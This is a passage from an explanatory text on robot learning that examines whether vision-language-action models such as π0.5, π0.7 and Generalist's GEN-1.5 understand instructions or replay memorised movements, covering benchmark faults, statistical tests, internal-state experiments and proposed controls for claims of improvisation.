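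The value 0.048 is not the probability that retraining made no difference. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends a Bayesian calculation as one way to estimate which policy is better. If we assume before the trials that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then after four successes in five for the retrained policy and none in five for the original, there is less than a 1% chance that the original is better. The data are therefore good evidence that retraining helped under the load, but they give a poor estimate of how reliable the retrained policy is.

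Both calculations treat the trials as independent, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared setup, operator or session can link them. If one way of mounting the load suited the retrained policy, all five of its trials would benefit, so an experimenter should remount the load between trials and run the policies in random order. Adding trials until *p* drops below 0.05 would also make false alarms more common. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a test that controls the false-alarm rate even when researchers check results as they arrive and stop early.

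Small differences take far more trials to detect. Telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy, according to *Physical AI*. The simulated rates under the load were 70% for the policy with recent history and 97% for the retrained one. If those rates held on the real robot, Fisher's test would need roughly 35 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those trials would compare only these two policies. Comparing the methods would also require several training runs of each, because the history-based policies varied so much from one run to the next.

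## Robot arms that follow instructions: understanding or replay

Many robot arms now take written instructions, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and must choose the right task from many. An arm that carries out an instruction is normally relying on earlier training. It may have learned to find the named object and act on it, or it may have learned to repeat a familiar movement when given a familiar sentence. Repeating the movement also works as long as everything is where it was in training.

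### What demonstrations leave open

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text, add a smaller network that generates movements, and train the combination on demonstrations. In π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, the language network has about 2.5 billion weights and the movement network about 430 million.

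Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain why this training can produce either kind of arm. Each demonstration pairs the camera images *s* and the instruction *ℓ* with an expert's movement *a*. π0.5 learns from these pairs by a method called flow matching. The training program draws a random movement *a*<sub>0</sub> and mixes it with the expert's:

*a<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *t*)*a*<sub>0</sub> + *ta*

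The value *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the expert's movement). The network receives the mixture, the images and the instruction, and must predict *a* − *a*<sub>0</sub>, the change from the noise to the expert's movement. If the expert moved 10 centimetres to the right and the random movement was 2 centimetres to the left, the correct prediction is 12 centimetres to the right. After training, the network starts from noise and follows its own predictions until it has a complete stretch of movement.

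Training minimises the squared error, so the best prediction is an average over the demonstrations that fit the input:

*v*\*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, *t* | *s*, *ℓ*) = E[*a* − *a*<sub>0</sub> | *a<sub>t</sub>*, *t*, *s*, *ℓ*]

If the bowl and the plate are in nearly the same places every time an expert demonstrates "put the bowl on the plate", the instruction predicts the movement almost by itself, and dropping *s* from the formula hardly changes the average. A network that finds the bowl and a network that has tied the instruction to a movement will then have about the same error on the demonstrations.

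Liu, Sima and colleagues describe similar shortcuts in *PerturBot* (2026). An arm that has only ever picked up the bowl may grasp it when told to push it, because the noun was enough to predict the action in training. In successful demonstrations, the arm always lifts after the gripper closes, so a trained arm may lift even when its gripper has closed on nothing. After ordinary training, π0.5 failed 82% of the 50 trials that tested this. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because they contain the same regularities.

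### LIBERO-PRO and the instructions that never arrived

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for these models, consists of simulated tasks in four groups. In the Spatial tasks, the robot moves a black bowl from various places to a plate, and in the Object tasks, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. The ten Goal tasks all use the same scene, and the Long tasks have two steps. LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects in only slightly different positions.

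In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested π0.5, its predecessor π0 and another model, OpenVLA, on altered versions of the tasks. The three models had average success rates between 82% and 99% on the original groups of tasks. Rewording an instruction made little difference, but when the objects started in different places, OpenVLA and π0 fell to about 0% and π0.5 to between 8% and 38%. All three scored 0% or 1% on new tasks that combined familiar objects and actions.

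In individual runs, when alphabet soup stood where the salad dressing should have been, the arm picked up the soup. When the researchers removed the target, the arm made nearly the same movement towards the empty place. It also put the salad dressing in the basket when the instruction was "xxx". Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models replay memorised movements and ignore the instruction.

Chen and colleagues report a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code that undermines part of this conclusion. For reworded instructions and new tasks, the benchmark stores the new wording inside a task file, but the code took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the old wording. In the new-task test, the arm therefore received the original instruction while the scoring program checked for the new task, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have scored zero. In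 the rewording test, the arm never received the new wording. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault.

The table compares π0.5's published scores on new tasks with those that Chen and colleagues obtained after correcting the code.

| Group of tasks | New tasks, first published score | New tasks, instruction delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 53% |
| Object | 1% | 11% |
| Goal | 0% | 21% |
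| Long | 1% | 17% |

The fault may not explain the whole difference. It did not affect the tests with moved objects, yet π0.5 scored 20% on the Spatial tasks in one paper and 47% in the other. On the other three groups, the two papers agree to within four percentage points. Still, the fault would produce near-zero scores like these, so they are no longer evidence that π0.5 cannot carry out a new task, which it does about a quarter of the time. The tasks are feasible, since a simple program that read the delivered instruction and had the objects' locations completed 90 of 100 new Object tasks.

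The results with moved, replaced and missing objects still hold, because those tests did not need a new instruction. The robustness to rewording also holds, since π0.5 still succeeded in 91% to 99% of runs once the reworded instructions reached it. The claim about nonsense instructions is more doubtful, because Zhou and colleagues don't explain how "xxx" reached the model. If it went through the same code, the arm was following a clear instruction to fetch the salad dressing.

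### Sensitive to words, but disobedient

*Encoded but Not in Control* includes a separate test in which researchers replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence and counted how often the arm still did the original task. On the Object tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 65%. The arm still did the original task most of the time, so the "xxx" example, which came from these tasks, may well have been genuine. On the Goal tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 12%, and the three other models tested dropped to between 4% and 12%.

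This difference makes sense because an arm can usually identify an Object task from the scene without the instruction, whereas the Goal tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Testing on Object alone would suggest that the arm hardly needs language, while testing on Goal alone would suggest that it depends on language almost completely.

A model can depend on an instruction without obeying it. The same researchers left each Object scene unchanged but changed the instruction to name another object within reach. The four models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs. On real arms, π0.5 did so in 81% of runs and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 94%. In simulation, π0.5 completed the new request 11.5% of the time, close to the 11% that Chen and colleagues found on their new Object tasks. Because the two groups' results agree, another delivery fault is unlikely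 to explain the failures.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 28 simulated tasks, each run 200 times under every change. Morgan and colleagues trained π0.5 and ACT, a smaller model without π0.5's earlier training on pictures and text. On tasks for two arms, π0.5's success rate fell, relative to its unaltered rate, by 64% when the instruction was reworded, 72% when there was none, 88% when it described another task and 91% when it consisted of random words. ACT's success rate barely changed under any of these conditions, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores its instructions. If so, this did not prevent ACT from outperforming π0.5 on the unaltered two-armed tasks, where it succeeded in 44.5% of runs and π0.5 in 12.6%.

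These drops in performance are evidence that the wording influences π0.5, but they do not show that it understands the words. The large drop when only the wording changed suggests, if anything, a failure of understanding, and may partly reflect how poorly π0.5 had learned these tasks. The drop when the instruction described another task is ambiguous, because an arm that follows instructions should also stop doing the original task. An observer has to look at what the arm does instead to tell whether it is following the new instruction or just failing.

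### The nearest familiar instruction

Chen and colleagues compare nuisance changes that leave the old movement correct, such as rewording the instruction or changing an object's appearance, with counterfactual changes that make the old movement wrong, such as swapping two objects' positions or asking for a different task.

They then describe two idealised policies. The first finds what the instruction refers to:

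*π*<sub>ground</sub>(*a* | *s*, *ℓ*) = *π*(*a* | *g*(*s*, *r*(*ℓ*)))

Here *r*(*ℓ*) is the thing the instruction refers to, such as the bowl, and *g* locates it in the current scene. The second policy is a lookup:

*π*<sub>lookup</sub>(*a* | *s*, *ℓ*) = *π*(*a* | *k*(*ℓ*)), where *k*(*ℓ*) = arg min<sub>*j*</sub> *d*(*f*(*ℓ*), *f*(*ℓ<sub>j</sub>*))

The function *f* turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and *d* measures how far apart two such lists are. *k* picks the training instruction *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* closest to the new one, and the arm makes the movement paired with that training instruction. The scene *s* does not appear on the right-hand side, so moving the bowl cannot change the arm's movement.

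A lookup policy should still work when an instruction is reworded, because the nearest training instruction stays the same. It should fail when objects swap places, because it selects the same movement, which is now wrong. A request for a new task will be closest to either the original instruction or that of another familiar task, so the arm will usually do the wrong thing. Each entry in the table is the average success over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 500 runs per group.

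| Change | Correct action | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As trained | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | Same | 96% | 92% |
| Object looks different | Same | 87% | 77% |
| Positions swapped | Different | 27% | 1% |
| New task | Different | 26% | 20% |

A benchmark made up mostly of nuisance changes would give both models high marks for robustness, and a model that ignored its input could do well on it. Liu and colleagues propose a score that prevents this. For one kind of input, such as language, *R* measures how much the predicted action changes when it should stay the same, and *S* measures how much of the required change the model makes when it should act differently:

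score = 2*S*(1 − *R*) / (*S* + (1 − *R*))

A model that ignores its instructions has a perfect *R* of 0, but its *S* is also 0, so it scores 0. After ordinary training, π0.5 scored 0.24 out of 1 for language.

Low success after a counterfactual change fits the lookup account, but an arm could also fail because it cannot reach the new position or because an unfamiliar scene makes its movements incoherent. To distinguish these explanations, Chen and colleagues examined what π0.5 did in 381 test runs with targeted changes. A person compared each run with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks in the training data. The arm followed a familiar but usually wrong behaviour in 69% of runs. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27%, and made no coherent movement in only 4%.

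A second person independently labelled 117 of the runs, and the two labellers agreed 91% of the time on whether the arm was following a familiar behaviour. A program also searched for the training demonstration most similar to each of 99 runs on Goal tasks, and for 87 of them it came from the task given in the human label. The labels therefore seem reliable. The 69% depends on which changes the researchers chose, so it is not the rate at which π0.5 would make such mistakes in a kitchen. Excluding the 90 runs in which a familiar behaviour could still be right or nearly right raises the share to 87%.

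When the arm did the wrong thing, it often repeated the original task. On the Spatial tasks, it put the bowl in its old destination in all 30 runs where the instruction named a new one. But when the researchers changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the arm carried out a third task in 21 of 30 runs, neither the original nor the one requested. The scene had not changed, so the new wording must have caused the switch, and ignoring the instruction cannot explain all the errors.

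### The right tracking, the wrong object

The Object tasks show that the lookup formula is incomplete. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs, whereas a script would have closed the gripper at the old coordinates. But when they swapped the positions of the target and another object, the arm usually reached for the object now in the target's old place.

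Nine further runs combined the two changes. The instruction stayed the same, but a different object replaced the target and stood 10 centimetres to one side of the target's original position. In all nine runs, the arm adjusted its reach to the new position and picked up the wrong object. It was therefore using its cameras to guide the movement, but not to check whether the object was the one named in the instruction.

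Feedback control can produce this adjustment without understanding, because it can guide a hand to any object, including the wrong one. An onlooker could easily mistake the adjustment for understanding, since the arm responds to the scene. Moving the target a short distance tests only the guidance. To test the choice of object, an experimenter has to put something else where the target was.

### Replacing the internal state

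Chen and colleagues next looked for the choice of task inside the network. In π0.5, the part that processes the images and the instruction produces a large set of temporary numbers, called a key-value cache, which the movement network reads whenever it generates an action. For 45 Goal runs in which the arm had carried out a familiar but wrong task, the researchers compared the cache with those that the ten training instructions produced in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest cache was the one for the task the arm carried out. When they compared only the words of the instructions, the closest match was that task in 22 runs.

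This is only a correlation, so the researchers then used state replacement. In one Object scene, for example, the arm might be told to fetch the soup while the milk was also on the table. Each time the movement network produced new movements, the researchers substituted the cache from the start of the milk task, which reflected that task's instruction and opening camera images. The real scene, the instruction given to the arm and the weights stayed the same. The researchers did this for all 50 possible pairings of an original and a substitute task, with four runs each. In the control runs, the movement network kept using the original task's cache.

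With the substitute cache, the gripper ended closer to the substitute task's object than to the original task's object in 109 of 200 runs. This happened in none of the 200 control runs. The arm completed the original task in every control run but in no run with the substitute cache, and it never completed the substitute task. In a similar experiment on GR00T N1.7, the gripper ended closer to the substitute task's object in 121 of 200 runs with the substitute cache and in no control runs.

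The experiment shows that the movement depends on this internal state, since replacing the state stopped the original task every time. It is weaker evidence that the substitute cache steered the arm towards a particular object. A cache from the wrong scene might disrupt the arm and leave it somewhere between the two objects. The arm would then be nearer the substitute object about half the time, which is close to the observed 55% (109 of 200).

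The runs within each pairing were also far from independent. In 25 of the 50 pairings, all four runs ended nearer the substitute object, and in 21 none did. The cache could be steering the arm for some pairs of objects but not others. The arm could also be stopping in much the same place every time, so that the layout determines which object is nearer. A useful control would be to substitute the cache from a third task whose object is somewhere else. If the cache steers the arm, the gripper should head for that third object.

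In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the camera images fixed and replaced the cache for a single prediction with one produced by a different instruction. They measured how well the resulting change in movement lined up with an expert's demonstration, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.44 for the task whose cache they had inserted and 0.18 for the other tasks. The direction of the change therefore depended on which task's cache they inserted, which general disruption would not explain.

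The arm's failure to complete the substitute task is less surprising given that the substitute cache came from the first moment of that task and never changed. The movement network therefore had no up-to-date view of the gripper approaching the object. The cache may contain enough information to set a direction but not enough to guide a grasp, or the outdated view alone may have prevented the grasp.

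State replacement also cannot settle whether the arm understands its instructions. A policy that properly found the named object in the scene would need to represent its choice somewhere, and replacing that representation would redirect the arm too. In recorded scenes from a real arm, Chen and colleagues redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of cases by changing only the instruction inside the cache. This held both for an ordinary model and for models they had trained to choose objects much more reliably. The evidence for lookup comes from the wrong tasks the arms carried out, while the replacements help to show where in the network the choice takes effect.

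### One instruction, several correct movements

If arms repeat familiar movements because each instruction came with only one kind of movement in training, demonstrations that pair each instruction with several kinds should help. Chen and colleagues tested this on a real UR5e arm that put one of four objects in a box. One model trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout. Two others also trained on 400 demonstrations, spread over four mirrored layouts, so that the same instruction required reaching in different directions. One of these two also processed matching demonstrations from different layouts together in each training step.

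| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Positions in no training layout | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The gain from 3 to 35 is far too large to be chance, and the number of demonstrations cannot explain it, because all three models had 400. In simulation, too, giving a model four times as many of the original demonstrations did not close the gap between familiar and swapped positions. The evidence that the matching helped the real arm is weaker, because a gap at least as large as 30 against 35 would occur about a quarter of the time even if the matching made no difference.

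The result supports the lookup account but does not prove it, because training on four layouts also gives a model practice at reaching more places, which may help any policy reach a new one. A simulation result from Chen and colleagues fits the lookup account more specifically. Their training data showed the same destination in different places, but every Spatial instruction still named the same black bowl. Before this training, the arm wrongly completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs that named a new destination. Afterwards it did so in 3 of 30. It still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a new object, however, so it had improved only at the choice its training data required.

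Varied demonstrations can also hurt performance. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored the Object scenes from front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the camera image, so the model had few cues for choosing the right movement. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. With left-to-right mirroring, which made the scenes look different, success was 93%.

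Even the improved models did much worse after counterfactual changes than on familiar tasks. With the language network frozen and training otherwise matched, the new method raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% with swapped positions and from 21% to 28% on new tasks. These experiments cover models trained further on a small set of tasks, so companies' claims that their largest models can do new tasks need separate testing.

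### Reasoning written before acting

Some vision-language-action models write a short description or plan before they move, such as "the gripper is now holding the cream cheese, so place it in the bowl." *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selected the action. Written reasoning can be functional without being faithful, so an observer who takes the text as the reason for the next movement may be mistaken.

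The usual training helps to explain why. *Do What You Say* (2025) gives the error that such a model minimises as a weighted sum:

*L* = *λ*<sub>reason</sub>*L*<sub>reason</sub> + *λ*<sub>act</sub>*L*<sub>act</sub>

The first term measures errors in the text, and the second measures errors in the movement. A network can reduce both by separately learning to write sensible text and to move correctly from the images. Neither term penalises a movement for disagreeing with the text.

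Researchers can test whether a robot's actions depend on the text by changing the text while keeping the images and weights the same. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), replacing a model's reasoning with a wrong version strongly influenced its decisions. The decisions therefore depended on the text in some way, but unsuitable text might disrupt a model just as any damaged input would. The result is more informative if the action changes in the way the new text calls for.

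Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, looked for this in a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, and a robot-arm model, DeepThinkVLA. In one example, the driving model was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text mentioned the green light for traffic going straight and called for acceleration. When the researchers replaced this with text that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the model planned to slow towards a stop. In an example with the robot arm, the text wrongly described the gripper as already holding the cream cheese. Correcting this made little difference to the next movement.

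They then tested corrections on a larger scale, using a second network that predicts whether a piece of reasoning will be correct and steers the wording as the model writes. In the driving model, the share of correct reasoning rose from 76% to 90%, as judged by another AI system. The collision rate fell by 30% on the 300 simulated drives where the uncorrected model had strayed furthest from the reference route. In the robot-arm model, the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69% to 90%, but the arm's task success rate stayed about the same over 1,509 simulated runs.

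DeepThinkVLA's text can determine which task the robot arm attempts, although a sentence in it about what the gripper is holding may have little effect on the next movement. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that when the model received a corrupted instruction on the Goal tasks, supplying the reasoning it had written for the correct instruction restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. This is compatible with Karnik and colleagues' result because they corrected statements about a scene already visible to the cameras, whereas the reasoning supplied here contained the missing task.

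## An air fryer and a dustpan: claims that robots improvise

Robot arms trained on a few tasks often repeat a familiar movement when an instruction asks for a new one. In 2026 two American companies claimed that models with far more training can do things they weren't trained to do. Physical Intelligence announced in April that π0.7, a successor to π0.5, had used an air fryer. In August Generalist showed a robot, trained with a brush, using a dustpan or a banana instead.

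A robot might do this by recall, if its training data contained nearly the whole task. Or it might do it by recombination, which means joining skills it learned in training on separate tasks, as a cook who can fry fish and fold tortillas might make a fish taco for the first time.

### Three ways to load an air fryer

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion weights. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain that besides the overall task it can receive an instruction for the next step. It can also receive pictures of how the scene should soon look, which a separate image generator produces.

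Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes three versions of the air fryer task. When the robot was told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it completed just part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person coached it with spoken steps such as "open the air fryer". The company then used the coach's instructions to train a high-level policy, a network that generates the next instruction from the scene and the instructions so far. With this network in the coach's place, the robot could do the task without a person.

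| Version | Source of the steps | Result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction | The robot's own software | Part of the task | The robot can start the task unaided |
| Coaching | A person watching the robot | Much better | The robot can carry out short instructions on an unfamiliar appliance |
| High-level policy | A network trained on the coach's instructions | About as good as coaching | A network can learn the steps without new recordings of an operator's movements |

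The coach supplies the order of the steps and judges when each one is finished or needs repeating. Morgan's shepherd did much the same for the sheepdog. But coaching alone is not enough, because the older models π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly even when coached. That comparison would be stronger if the coach did not know which model was running.

The wording of instructions can greatly affect how well a robot performs a task. A TechCrunch report, reposted by BusinessGhana as *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, quotes Physical Intelligence researcher Lucy Shi on an early air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After about half an hour of work on how to explain the task to the model, the success rate rose to 95%. If the model's weights stayed the same, only the people had learned. The robot must already have had the necessary skills, but the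 experiment doesn't show whether the better wording would help in another kitchen. Someone who hadn't helped write the instructions could test them there with a different air fryer.

The high-level policy may choose each step from what the cameras show, or it may simply repeat the coach's usual list. An experimenter could test this by starting with the air fryer already open and seeing whether the policy skips the first step. As another control, the experimenter could replace the policy with the coach's sentences played on a timer. If the robot did equally well, the policy would be no better than a fixed script.

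It is also hard to tell how reliable each version is. Ai and colleagues give one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer, so a robot that never closed the air fryer could score 75% without ever finishing the task. Their text does not give the number of runs.

### A washer, a banana and a dustpan

Generalist began claiming in April, with an earlier model called GEN-1, that its robots improvise. According to the company, when a washer slipped in the gripper of a robot packing car parts, the robot might put it down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. Generalist calls such recoveries "well outside the training distribution". Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) and The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces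 GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) both attribute the claims of improvisation to the company. A reader commenting on the second article goes further and takes the washer example as a sign of "genuine adaptability".

Generalist does not report how often these recoveries happened or how often they failed. GEN-1 was pretrained on half a million hours of data from people doing manual work while wearing devices, and people often drop and regrasp things. Its later training included reinforcement learning and human guidance, either of which could have taught it what to do when a washer slips.

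The company reports that its earlier model, GEN-0, averaged 64% success on three tasks with pretraining and 19% without it. But these are rates of task completion, and a robot can complete a task without improvising.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the source of the dustpan example, describes training the company's next model, GEN-1.5, on five minutes of recordings of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. The company then gave the robot other tools. The robot swept the block with a banana, but used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl.

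GEN-1.5 can also attempt a task after a single example, without any change to its weights. The dustpan is not a case of this, because the brush recordings had already changed the model's weights. TecnoAndroid's *Generalist AI, i robot imparano guardando video e improvvisano* describes the dustpan soon after explaining that a short video is enough to set the robot to work, so a reader could easily confuse the two.

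Reports also differ on what the robot did. In TecnoAndroid's version, it used the dustpan like a broom and flung the block into the container. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes the robot pushing the block onto the dustpan with its other hand, then lifting and tipping the pan. Both may be accurate, since Generalist mentions "a variety of means". The difference matters because sweeping with a dustpan is the old movement with a new object, whereas lifting the block requires different contacts in a different order.

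The banana is weaker evidence for the same reason. A robot that sweeps with whatever it finds in the brush's place would also sweep with a banana, even if its network did not represent the banana as long and stiff enough for the job.

In another case, reported by TecnoAndroid, a two-armed robot failed to get money out of a purse with its right gripper and switched to its left. An engineer who was there said this had never happened before, which makes the switch more surprising but also less reliable. If the right gripper had failed 200 times before without a switch, the robot would have changed hands after only about one failure in 200, and a stray movement could be that rare too.

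The films may be the best of many takes, and Generalist doesn't report how many attempts it made at any of these acts. The table lists a suggested control for each act.

| Act | Another explanation that fits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Regrasping a slipped washer | Reinforcement learning or human guidance taught it | Run a copy of the model saved before those stages |
| Sweeping with a banana | The robot sweeps with anything in the brush's place | Offer a limp ribbon there, with a stiff ruler beside it |
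| Lifting a block with a dustpan | The sight of a dustpan sets off a habit from pretraining | Run a copy with no brush training and a copy trained on an unrelated task |
| Taking a sheet of paper off the bowl | The robot moves any loose paper within reach | Lay the paper beside the bowl |
| Switching grippers | A stray movement happened to help | Compare how often the robot switches after failed and successful grips |

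For the dustpan, the copy with no brush training corresponds to the unprompted model, and the copy with unrelated training corresponds to the wrongly prompted one. If either copy still tipped the block into the bowl, the robot would not have needed the brush recordings to do this.

Some of the acts Generalist describes did not help with the task. After taking the paper off the bowl to put a block inside, the robot sometimes put the paper back. Models trained only to put one block in one bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour. These acts look more like habits learned from recordings of people tidying than solutions to a problem. Some of the useful improvisations may be habits too. Generalist also reports, without figures, that improvisation becomes stronger the less it trains the model on the new task, which again suggests that the improvisation comes from pretraining.

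### Searching the training data

A robot cannot be recalling a task that its training data do not contain, so both companies searched their data for similar events.

Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, plus material from DROID, an open dataset recorded with a Franka robot arm. The company considers these quite different from what π0.7 did. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. (TechCrunch counts only two relevant recordings in all, one of an air fryer closing and one of the bottle.)

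Every step that earned a point therefore had a precedent. The DROID clip covers opening the air fryer and putting something in, the home recordings cover closing it, and picking things up is among the most common things robot arms do. π0.7 still had to perform these steps with different arms and a sweet potato, and to add the closing step at the end. This is a modest case of recombination, and calling the task unseen overstates its novelty.

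A search could easily miss the two home recordings because of their labels. Both labels spell "airfryer" as one word, so a search for the exact phrase "air fryer" would have found neither. One label describes putting the basket on the leftmost side of the counter and doesn't mention closing anything.

Generalist searched 1,891,392 scenes using a nearest-neighbour language search. Such a search usually compares descriptions by meaning, as the lookup policy did with instructions, and returns those closest to the query, so it can find matches despite differences in spelling and wording. Generalist says the nearest scenes bear little resemblance to the dustpan task.

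However, a language search compares descriptions, and a description leaves out most of what happens. If those scenes covered the half-million hours that Generalist had collected by April, each would last about 16 minutes on average. Someone might label such a scene "cleaning the kitchen" and not mention the few seconds in which a person lifts crumbs with a dustpan. The same movement can also have another name, since sliding a spatula under a pancake and tipping it onto a plate involves much the same contacts as lifting a block with a dustpan.

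If the data contain *k* relevant scenes and the search finds each one with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that it finds none is

(1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If the search has a 10% chance of finding each relevant scene (*d* = 0.1), it would miss all of them 12% of the time when there are 20 and 59% of the time when there are five. Nobody outside the company knows *d*, but Generalist could estimate it by having people watch some of the video, note every time someone lifts an object with a flat tool, and check how many of those scenes the search returns.

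Watching a random sample would not rule out rare events. If people watched 3,000 scenes and saw no such movement, the 95% upper bound on its frequency would be about 0.1%, so nearly 1,900 scenes in the whole collection could still contain it. A better search would use the robot's own movement with the dustpan as the query and look for recordings in which hands and objects move similarly.

Neither kind of search covers what a model learned from the web before its robot training. π0.7 started from Google's Gemma 3, which had already learned from pictures and text, and π0.7's image generator also learned from web data. Physical Intelligence thinks that π0.7's knowledge of air fryers probably came from both the web and the robot recordings. Web pictures could show that food goes in the drawer, but they would reveal little about how hard to pull the handle. The searches should miss less for Generalist,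 which trains its models from scratch on recordings of physical work.

### What one example adds

GEN-1.5 has a memory of 30 seconds. To show it a task, an engineer inserts into this memory an example lasting 3 to 12 seconds, recorded with handheld grippers or by the robot itself. The example contains both movements and camera images, and the rest of the memory holds the robot's current observations. Generalist tested this on ten short tasks, including opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet. The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average, without any change to the model's weights. After ten training steps on five minutes of recordings for each task, the average was 83%.

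According to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, Wired journalists who watched the robots noticed that they were inconsistent, and the company confirmed that skills from a single example are less reliable than trained ones.

The model that reached 83% had its weights changed, but it also learned from about 50 demonstrations instead of one, so the gap between 59% and 83% does not measure the benefit of changing the weights alone. A fairer comparison would train the model for ten steps on the same single example.

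It is also unclear how much of the 59% is due to the example. A robot trained on household work may twist the lid off a jar simply because there is a jar in front of it. If it did the right thing 40% of the time with no example, the example would add only 19 percentage points. Generalist does not report how often the robot succeeds without an example or with the wrong one.

A third control would replay the movements in the example exactly, which might be enough when the objects are in nearly the same places. Generalist's videos show the robot handling new positions and sizes. It could also follow an example from a simulator, although its pretraining included no simulated data. These cases are evidence against simple replay, but they are also reported without success rates.

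In another experiment, Generalist put two examples into the memory, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both in one continuous sequence, with movements in between that neither example contained. It may have recombined the two examples, but the pretraining data may well include the whole sequence, because people who unzip a pouch often take something out next. A better test would use two tasks that people rarely do together, such as unzipping a pouch and then twisting the lid off a jar.

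Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. 华尔街见闻 similarly says that an example lasting a few seconds can only show a robot what to do now, not teach it from scratch how to grasp things. This is convincing. In the evolved maze robots, too, experience selected between two behaviours that evolution had already produced, though GEN-1.5 has many more to select from.

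Many small changes to a model's weights can have a large combined effect, which weakens one of the company's arguments for this view. Ten training steps change the weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist takes this as a sign that training only slightly rearranges what the model already knows. But suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and a weight for each input that is randomly +1 or −1. Most of the products of inputs and weights cancel out, so their sum is typically about 100 in size. If training moves every weight by 0.0015 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 15, so a 0.15% change in the weights shifts the neuron's total input by 15% of its usual size. The small amount of practice is better evidence for Generalist's view, since five minutes of recordings would hardly be enough for a model that knew nothing about handling objects.

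### Controls in the π0.7 experiments

Ai and colleagues ran several controls that help test whether π0.7 was recalling its training data, though most concern tasks other than the air fryer. The model trained partly on runs by earlier models, but as a precaution the team excluded any such runs on the tasks that would test generalisation.

In one experiment, the researchers reversed a task from the training data, in which robots cleared a table by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. They asked for seven dishes and utensils to go in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. A robot that repeated the usual arrangement would score 0 out of 12, so a high score is good evidence that the instruction can override a habit. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models.

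A second reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, is less informative. Four of its six points are for opening and closing the two doors, and a robot could earn those while doing the task in the familiar direction. π0.7 also needed the generated pictures to succeed at it, so its success depended partly on the image generator.

Ai and colleagues also trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. They compared both with the full model on short tasks for which they had collected no data. The version without the varied data did much worse than the full model, but the other version did not. Both had the same amount of data, so variety must have made the difference. But this result fits recombination and recall equally well, since varied data contain more skills to combine and are also more likely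 to contain something close to the test tasks.

Removing only the closest matches would separate the two better. The company could train a smaller model without the DROID clip and the two home recordings, train another without three unrelated recordings, and coach both through the air fryer task. If the first model did much worse, the closest matches would have mattered a great deal.

The best evidence for recombination is π0.7's shirt folding on a pair of heavy UR5e arms. Physical Intelligence had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light arms and never on the UR5e pair. With the help of generated pictures, π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e arms in 80% of runs. Ten expert operators who had never folded a shirt with those arms succeeded 80.6% of the time in their first three tries. It is easier to be sure that this task was new, because the company knows which robot made each recording,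 however the recording is labelled.

People operating the small arms often tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth, but π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms. It may have learned that grip from other tasks on the UR5e. If so, using it to fold cloth would be a clear case of recombination.

### A test with matched tasks and wrong examples

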